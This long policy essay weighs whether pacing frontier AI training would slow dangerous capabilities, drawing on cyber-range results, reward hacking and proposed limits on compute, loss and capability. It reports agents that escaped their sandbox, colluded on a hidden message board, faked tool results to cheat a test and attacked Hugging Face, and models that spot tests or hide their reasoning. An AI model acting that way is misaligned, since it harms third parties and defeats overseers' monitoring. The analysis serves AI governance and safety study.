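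So at least in those two cases, lack of compute did not cause the failure. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have appeared since the August study, but neither fact makes it likely that existing agents could run a research programme alone through a pause.

If developers stopped training new models, researchers could keep using existing ones as assistants. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. A halt would therefore not return research to its pace before these assistants existed, but it would stop each new model from making the next round of research faster still.

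### Research without bigger experiments

A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers test promising ideas at several sizes. People disagree about how much algorithmic progress (better results from the same compute) would continue if the compute for these tests stopped growing.

GPT-5 supports the view that pacing would slow progress outside pretraining. OpenAI's new post-training methods worked on a smaller model, but Epoch AI thinks that applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or experimental compute than the company could spare.

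Those who expect progress to continue point out that researchers can use compute more carefully when they have less of it, and that agents now provide much more labour to design experiments and write code. Whether this labour can replace compute is partly an economic question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used a standard formula, which with equal weights gives research output *R* from compute *K* and labour *L* as

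*R* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the table, compute stays at 1 and only labour increases, for two invented elasticities.

| Labour | Research output, elasticity 0.5 | Research output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

With compute fixed, adding agents can at most double research output if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, but keeps increasing output if the elasticity is 2. The simpler of Whitfill and Wu's two ways of fitting the data suggests that labour can readily replace compute. The other accounts for the growing size of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for a realistic experiment every year, and suggests that labour can hardly replace compute at all.

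A pause might ease this second problem, because frontier models would stop growing. The same chips could run as many full-sized experiments in the fifth year as in the first, if the rules still allowed them. Research would lack the extra compute it needs to speed up, but it would not need more each year to maintain its pace.

Evidence from Anthropic can support either side. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates that this sped up capabilities progress only about 2-fold. That is close to the 1.8 in the table, which might suggest that compute is limiting research. But the 12-fold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, people may overrate their tools, and new ideas may be getting harder to find.

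METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said it did so partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

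These findings do not establish that compute no longer matters much, though they are often read that way. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Steady growth at that rate can support a lot of progress even if it doesn't explain why progress accelerated, which is what METR was trying to explain. METR's investigation found no bottleneck, but it looked at a company whose supply of chips was growing very fast. Research could go quite differently at a company whose supply had stopped growing. In a note on the economics of AI research, METR (2026) earlier considered shortages of data, compute and experiments. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, but it did not rule them out either.

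Algorithmic progress also weakens any government limit on the size of a training run. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After five years, a company limited to the size of today's largest run could train models that would take 32 times as much compute with today's methods. Without the limit, training compute would also keep growing fivefold a year, for a combined yearly gain of tenfold. Measured in doublings, the capped company would keep 30% of that growth, as long as it had enough compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

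Progress outside pretraining might not have enough compute under a cap on chips. Agents and experiments would draw on the same fixed supply, so running more AI researchers would leave fewer chips to test their ideas. OpenAI staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The company's supply was growing when they answered, and the same 30% would be harder to give up in the third year of a freeze.

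## Whether the growth that remains is the dangerous kind

Deployed AI would probably keep improving if training stopped, though at a fraction of its usual rate. People who want a slowdown for safety reasons care which capabilities would still grow. They would worry much more about agents getting better at breaking into networks than at filing invoices.

### What the time is for

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the option of buying time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", according to the text Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei most stresses using the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers had little to study. Today's models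 give researchers plenty to study, and they also help with the work. One commenter Mowshowitz quotes thinks agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might determine the outcome.

Another aim is to avoid abilities that nobody has prepared for. Nobody can tell which abilities a better pretrained model will bring, so every new model carries some risk. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the letter, expects new models every couple of weeks that make the consequences of misuse and misalignment significantly more serious.

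Many signatories also want to prevent runaway self-improvement, which Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compares to a nuclear chain reaction.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that security measures or oversight would help at all once self-improvement begins in earnest. He would use a pause to make sure nobody builds self-improving systems. In his view, a pause that ended on schedule would have failed even if it had produced better monitoring tools.

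### Unused ability as a reason to pause

Those who support a pause often welcome the growth that would remain. If a model's weights stay the same for two years, researchers can study it for that long without a new model making their findings outdated. Safety testers could use the time to develop better tests, which might take years for a model like Astra. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

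A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch how people use it, change its safeguards, and withdraw it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage.

During a slowdown, the public would still benefit from the unused potential that 80,000 Hours sees in today's models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models and would keep adopting AI without them.

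A narrower pause would stop only the training that makes AI better at AI research and long-term strategy. It might even speed up some of the benefits, because companies could put the freed chips and staff into specialised models for biology or materials science. But it would be much harder to enforce than a simple cap on computing power, because inspectors would have to check what data and practice tasks went into every large training run, and companies would argue about borderline cases.

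Both these supporters and the critics who say that progress would move to harnesses and tools think existing models have a great deal of unused ability. The critics conclude that a limit on training would not slow AI much, while the supporters conclude that people would give up little by accepting one.

Both can be right only if useful abilities and dangerous ones depend on different layers. Some do. For example, connecting an agent to a hospital's records makes it more useful to doctors but no better at hacking. But a harness that lets an agent work on one problem for two days without losing track helps with both drug discovery and attacks on networks. Supporters therefore need evidence about dangerous abilities in particular.

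### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as separate agents, each with its own task on an isolated virtual computer. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to the agents.

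*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked on every task.

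After that, the agents spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. They had read a published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject their answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents ended their own runs to collect information about it for the others. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results faked by agents, although these were trial runs that were easy to spot. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

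The investigation covered one week and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions, at all the major AI companies.

The incident is the best evidence that danger can come from how people arrange and equip models. The message board gave the agents a shared memory, a way to divide up work and a pool of computing power, which is roughly what a harness for a team of agents provides. OpenAI thinks this let them do much more than any one agent could have, though nobody has measured how much more. The main model was only comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical, where Critical means a model can break into many well-defended systems without human help.

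Training also mattered. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment both became more common during an RL run that contributed to the model. It suspects the communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. The RL runs for this generation of research models began in May and June, so a ban on new RL from the start of May would have prevented the incident, but a ban on pretraining larger models probably would not have.

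### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the most useful measurements of dangerous abilities by layer. It tests agents on short hacking problems and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The table gives results from several of its studies.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, same token budget | 32-step attack on a company network | 1.7 steps (GPT-4o) | 9.8 steps (Claude Opus 4.6) |
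| Newer model | Well-defended company network | No run succeeded (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Every completed run succeeded (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| 20 times as many tokens, best models | Length of hacking problem solved 80% of the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| 20 times as many tokens, one recent model | Length of hacking problem solved 80% of the time | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

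The first row comes from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released over 18 months. Newer models raised the average nearly sixfold at a budget of 10 million tokens, while increasing the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, added at most 59%.

Inference compute looks more powerful on the shorter hacking problems. The lengths in the last two rows are the time a skilled person would need, and come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI had estimated that, with the smaller budget, this length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. The sevenfold increase from 2 hours to 14 is therefore equivalent to about 13 months of new models, and anyone who can pay for the tokens can get it immediately.

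Even the larger budget costs little. In AISI's earlier study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. But the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

Older models also gained less from larger token budgets. Until late 2025, many lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly raised the cost. In cybersecurity, better models therefore seem to make extra inference compute more useful, so a pause in training would also reduce the future gains from larger budgets.

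AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the sharpest contrast between models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

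AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company, but they don't explain why Sol always failed and both Astra models always succeeded. AISI thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results.

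Other groups' results also suggest that the model is the main constraint. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which set AI attackers against AI defenders, Opus 4.6 beat every other model by a wide margin on every platform. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), removing standard tools such as a text editor or a command line lowered performance only slightly, because the agents generally found simple workarounds. Governments therefore can't expect to make a capable model safe by withholding ordinary tools.

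A limit on training would thus slow the growth of hacking ability considerably, after a delay while attackers learned to spend more on the models they had. The limit would have to cover RL as well as pretraining. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai made its model GLM-5.3 much better at cybersecurity tasks by applying its existing fine-tuning recipe, which includes RL, to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks.

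Defenders would gain from the remaining growth too. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 computers. In another, it cut the number of compromised computers by 45%. Smaller models that organisations can run on their own machines also defended competently in some tests, and the researchers expect instructions tailored to each model to close much of the remaining gap. Writing those instructions is harness work, which companies could do during a pause.

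### Models that nobody can recall

The argument that companies can watch and withdraw a fixed model does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but only by two weeks.

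There are still good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and no company can change or discontinue the model the hospital relies on. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Even in the Hugging Face incident, a Chinese open model helped with the defence, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026).

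AISI found that the best open models it tested by mid-2026 matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models are also cheap to run. A 100-million-token attempt on the 32-step range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro completed less of the range than the other two.

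In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

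A one-in-ten success rate is still useful to an attacker, because seven independent attempts give about even odds of at least one success and the attacker can tell when a break-in has worked. But failed attempts could alert real defenders, which the range does not simulate. More attempts would also not help with the steps Kimi K3 could not complete at all. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

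Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. A pause that did not bind open-weight developers would do little to prevent this. If the pause bound every developer and also covered the release of weights, the most capable models might stay on their owners' servers, where the owners could keep monitoring them.

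Even a pause that came too late to stop such a release would help defenders. They currently have a few months to prepare for each new level of attack before the next one arrives. With no new models, they could spend years securing their systems against attacks that improved slowly. Attackers would still improve their harnesses, but AISI's tests suggest that this would help them less than a new model would.

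### Biological misuse

Biology is harder to judge because there is much less public evidence on the separate effects of models, tools and inference compute. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

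*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat result like that one may only mean the test gave the model no good way to use more compute. In addition, HealthBench measures medical advice rather than dangerous laboratory work.

Still, the same difficulty should apply to biological weapons. A hacking agent can find out within seconds whether an attempt has worked and try again thousands of times. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to run physical experiments, which need materials and skill and may take weeks. A harness can't make these experiments much shorter while people do the laboratory work.

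The model's knowledge, and its ability to give sound advice without testing that advice, are therefore probably the tighter constraint. This could change if harnesses connected agents to specialised biological design software or automated laboratories. Governments could control access to such laboratories, and to the companies that make genetic material, much more easily than they could control a text file of instructions. The specialised biology models that a narrow pause would allow are a more direct worry, because training on biology could increase dangerous as well as useful knowledge.

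### Loss of control

Harnesses matter most when the danger is that an agent acts against the wishes of its users and developers. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. With ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, that rate could drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

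OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and this was only one type of test. But a hundredfold difference between two setups of the same model is large, and it means that work on harnesses can reduce danger as well as add to it. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California told PYMNTS that once a system can start work by itself, permissions and human approval become the real safety work. People could improve both during a pause in training.

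The same freedom would let others equip agents badly. Giving agents more inference compute can also make them riskier. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer sometimes moved on to more dangerous strategies instead of giving up. A limit on training would not stop a customer from running a thousand agents on an impossible problem.

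Models also differ in how they behave in the same harness. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on simulated office work. With full support from one harness, GPT-5.4 took unsafe actions in 7% of cases and Claude Opus in 23%. More capable models were not consistently safer or more dangerous. Without that support, 39% to 65% of runs ended within three steps. A safety test on a poorly equipped agent would therefore have shown little about how the same model behaves when it is equipped to do the job.

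New models can increase the danger. AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Amodei fears a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July but more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

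A pause would hold back the capability half of that combination but not the number of agents, which depends on inference chips, and 1,200 agents is a small number for a large AI company. I would therefore treat the harness, including its permissions and monitoring, as the tighter constraint on loss of control over a year or two. The model would matter more as it got better at evading those controls.

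### Self-improvement

Runaway self-improvement depends more on training than the other dangers do. A full halt to training breaks the cycle, because agents can still propose better training methods but nobody can use them to produce new weights.

Agents could still rewrite their own harnesses. The experiments described earlier suggest that this brings a quick gain but levels off after a few rounds rather than becoming a runaway process, at least with the models available so far.

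The July incident gives some reason for caution. The agents carried out research for several days, divided the work among themselves and built on each other's discoveries without anyone organising them to do so. But their goal was narrow, and they still often got in each other's way and spent days on a problem that did not exist. Open-ended AI research needs better judgement than that, and existing agents have done such research poorly.

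The greater risk may be a sudden catch-up when training resumes. Researchers and agents could collect ideas for better training methods during a long pause, and companies could then apply them all to the first new models, just when those models would be most able to speed up the next round of training.

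## What a limit could measure besides pretraining

A pacing rule has to limit something that an inspector can measure. If the rule leaves out RL, inference compute and harnesses, developers can shift their effort to those and still comply. If it includes them, inspectors have to see much more of what companies do, and perhaps of what their customers do. The table compares six candidates.

| What the rule measures | RL | Inference compute | Harnesses | Who can check it | How a developer could comply and still advance |
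|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a model | Yes, if the rule counts it | No | No | Outsiders, roughly | Train more efficiently |
| Compute spent on capabilities research | Yes | Only in research | Barely | Auditors with company records | Relabel research as safety or product work |
| Pretraining loss | No | No | No | Anyone allowed to run the pretrained model | Do more RL |
| Capability in tests | Yes | Up to the test's budget | Only the harness in the test | Testers with access to unreleased models | Improve the harness after the test |
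| AI's speed-up of research | Yes | Yes | Inside the company | People with access to internal data | Credit staff with the agents' work |
| Behaviour and use after release | Yes | Yes | On the company's own servers | The company and its auditors | Keep the best system for internal use |

### Training compute

Several laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has to assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that a US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 机器之心.

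Compute appealed to regulators because a large run needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and because more pretraining used to bring fairly predictable gains. Better training methods have weakened the link between compute and capability. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

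Companies also need chips for experiments and other research, so an outsider can't learn much about the size of any one training run by counting the chips in a data centre. Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. If training methods improve threefold a year, a threshold ten times lower offsets about two years of that improvement.

The European threshold covers some work after pretraining. The Act's preamble includes compute used to improve a model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so a large RL run should count. Caputo doubts that the wording covers reasoning models unless it is read quite broadly. Inference after release doesn't count. Neither does a harness, because the threshold applies to models, not the systems people build around them.

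In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took 300 to 400 million chip-hours. Anyone with its weights could therefore use 100 million chip-hours for further training before this criterion applied, and no amount of rewriting the harness would trigger it.

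A broader rule would count all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't escape by renaming their activities. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They prefer to exempt several kinds of work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, though the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. Officials could drop those two exemptions if they found them too hard to judge.

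Work on harnesses would mostly escape the limit. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for most research, but it would leave out harness searches, since a search through 60 harnesses costs only about $20,000. A company could also present improvements to its coding agent as product development.

### Pachocki's limits on loss

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

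PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the limits rising as safety improved. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) observes that their note has no number, deadline or arbiter either.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure. Developers use different test texts and different mixtures of training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows how low loss can go. Since he expects smaller drops to bring larger leaps near that minimum, successive limits would have to be closer together, by amounts nobody can work out in advance.

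Part of the comparison problem has a simple fix. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes the effect of longer or shorter tokens. For a loss *L* per token and an average of *b* bytes per token,

bits per byte = *L* / (*b* × ln 2)

A model with a loss of 0.76 per 4-byte token and one with a loss of 0.95 per 5-byte token both come to 0.27 bits per byte, so they compress the text equally well. Measuring in bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on little code would score poorly on OpenAI's codebase, however capable it was at other tasks. Suleyman also says companies will need other test sets, since Microsoft could use OpenAI's only with permission. An auditor could keep a varied test text secret and run every company's pretrained model on it.

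Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks loss is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers the loss even when the compute stays the same. Mowshowitz, who reproduces both comments, also finds loss useful but says it is "missing at least half the picture".

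### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's loss curve partly to encourage shared measures. Loss has several advantages as a measure, which 机器之心 describes in its account of the exchange. It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not max out as benchmarks do. A change in loss can be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, which leaves time to stop.

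Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't capture the effect of RL, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

He also invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to control it. A developer could change how the training algorithm slows its adjustments near the end of a run, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Each of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model after RL. Customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing this. To look weaker on a test of finished abilities, a company would have to sell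 a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If pretraining were capped, developers would probably do much more RL on smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might even slip next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

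Kaplan's evidence that more pretraining is safer comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

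That weakness is central to the disagreement. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* adds that, by Kaplan's own account, Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the models that monitor for misconduct can get stronger at the same rate, but this is as much a hope as a finding. Four audit scores can't establish whether a better pretrained model behaves better or is just better at hiding what it does.

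In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites another problem raised by Anthropic, that developers could spend the time under a pretraining limit looking for better training methods and then apply them when the limit rose.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measures:

- a score for capability after training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
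- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and of how far people remain involved
- embedded evaluators, who could test models that the company has not released
- a delay after training before the company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one

A limit based on capability tests would cover gains from reinforcement learning, which a limit based on loss would miss. How much of the effect of harnesses it covers would depend on how testers run the tests.

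### Tests of what the system can do

Roughly, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points stronger scores 73%. When models master an old benchmark, researchers can add a harder one and keep the same scale, provided that some models have taken both.

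The score still depends on who does the testing. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Epoch AI's version of the index and 174.6 in Anthropic's. The two versions use different benchmarks, so the gap may not come from the harness. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setups. A law that set a limit of 170 would need to name a version and a setup, because Claude Fable 5.1 is under that limit in Epoch AI's version and over it in Anthropic's.

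Task-based tests are easier to interpret because they express capability as the length of job a model can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these tests are also becoming harder to build. To learn how long a task takes a skilled person, researchers may have to pay several people to do it, which is slow and expensive when the task takes a month. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. That is a fair objection to precise limits, but it goes too far for a rule that only has to detect large jumps.

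Harnesses also weaken Kaplan's argument that a company can't make its capability score look low without selling a worse product or lying. A company could honestly submit a new model in a plain harness, pass the test, and release a better harness a month later. On ARC-AGI-3, a limit of 80% would have allowed GPT-6 Astra in the official harness but blocked the same weights in the better one. A capability limit therefore has to name the harness and the token budget or leave a margin for what people will add afterwards, and it probably has to do both.

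### A margin for later gains

Suppose a government wants to ensure that, for two years after a model's release, no AI system can solve, with an 80% success rate, hacking problems that would take a skilled person more than 24 hours. AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how far below that limit a new model would have to test.

A limit should first allow for later improvements to the harness. If those improvements add as much capability as three months of new models, and the length of the problems models can solve doubles every 4.7 months, the better harness multiplies that length by 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6.

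Tokens would also get cheaper. If their price halved every year, the same money would buy four times as many after two years. In AISI's tests, using 20 times as many tokens increased the length of the problems models could solve sevenfold. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, four times as many tokens would increase it about 2.5-fold.

Together, the two gains multiply the time horizon by 3.8, so the model would have to score no more than 6.3 hours in testing. At the usual pace of improvement, leaving that margin would mean forgoing about nine months of progress.

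The test budget matters even more than the harness here. AISI's best models would fail with the larger budget, where they reached 14 hours, but would easily pass with the smaller one, where they reached only 2 hours. A tester limited to the smaller budget would have to divide the ceiling by another seven, to 54 minutes.

Frequent retesting makes the margin smaller. If the government could retest a model every six months and order the company to restrict it when it came too close to the limit, the margin would need to allow for only six months of cheaper tokens. The factor would fall from 3.8 to about 1.9 and the ceiling would rise to 12.3 hours. At that ceiling, developers would lose four and a half months of progress, so they would gain from letting inspectors in. Retesting doesn't reduce the margin for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. Their margin would have to cover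 both better harnesses and further training by other people, for as long as anyone might use the models.

These factors are guesses from a few experiments, and a margin can't protect against a discovery much larger than any past one. But the biggest surprise so far, reasoning, came with new reinforcement learning, and a company that made a similar discovery that way would have a new model to submit for testing.

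### How much AI speeds up research

A rule could instead limit how fast AI improves AI. Such a limit would cover progress in pretraining, RL and the company's own harnesses, because agents work on all three. The hard part is deciding what to measure.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines labour acceleration as how much faster a company's employees would have to work to match the benefit of AI assistance. Progress speeds up by less than labour does, because experiments also need compute. A fivefold limit would stop Anthropic if it applied to the 12-fold productivity gain that staff estimated, but not if it applied to the twofold speed-up in capabilities that METR estimated.

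Surveys of employees are a poor basis for a legal limit. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Employees would have even more reason to give low answers if high ones could halt their work.

Getting hard data requires deep access to the company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided measures of its pretraining, RL and training compute, test results for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and made that argument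 untenable.

METR admits that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. A government enforcing a limit on research speed would be in the same position as the public unless its own officials could see the data.

Amodei proposes a limit that doesn't require measuring speed. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic released Fable models in June, August and November, so a wait of that length would keep its researchers roughly one release behind. The company has begun with a 14-day wait, which would make much less difference.

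Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside can verify the 14 days, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. The same goes for Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, since no outsider saw the original schedule. Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about a delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check both promises. They would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

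### Rules on deployment

A limit could also apply to the finished system. Amodei would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. His proposed mandatory risk assessments would also cover use inside the company. Otherwise, a company could keep its most capable system from customers and use it to build the next one without a risk assessment.

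Tests before release are not enough, because even developers don't test every setup in which their models will work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company is still working to cover more deployment harnesses. It also reports that models which often reason about what a tester wants respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the opposite, which is a good reason to watch behaviour after release as well.

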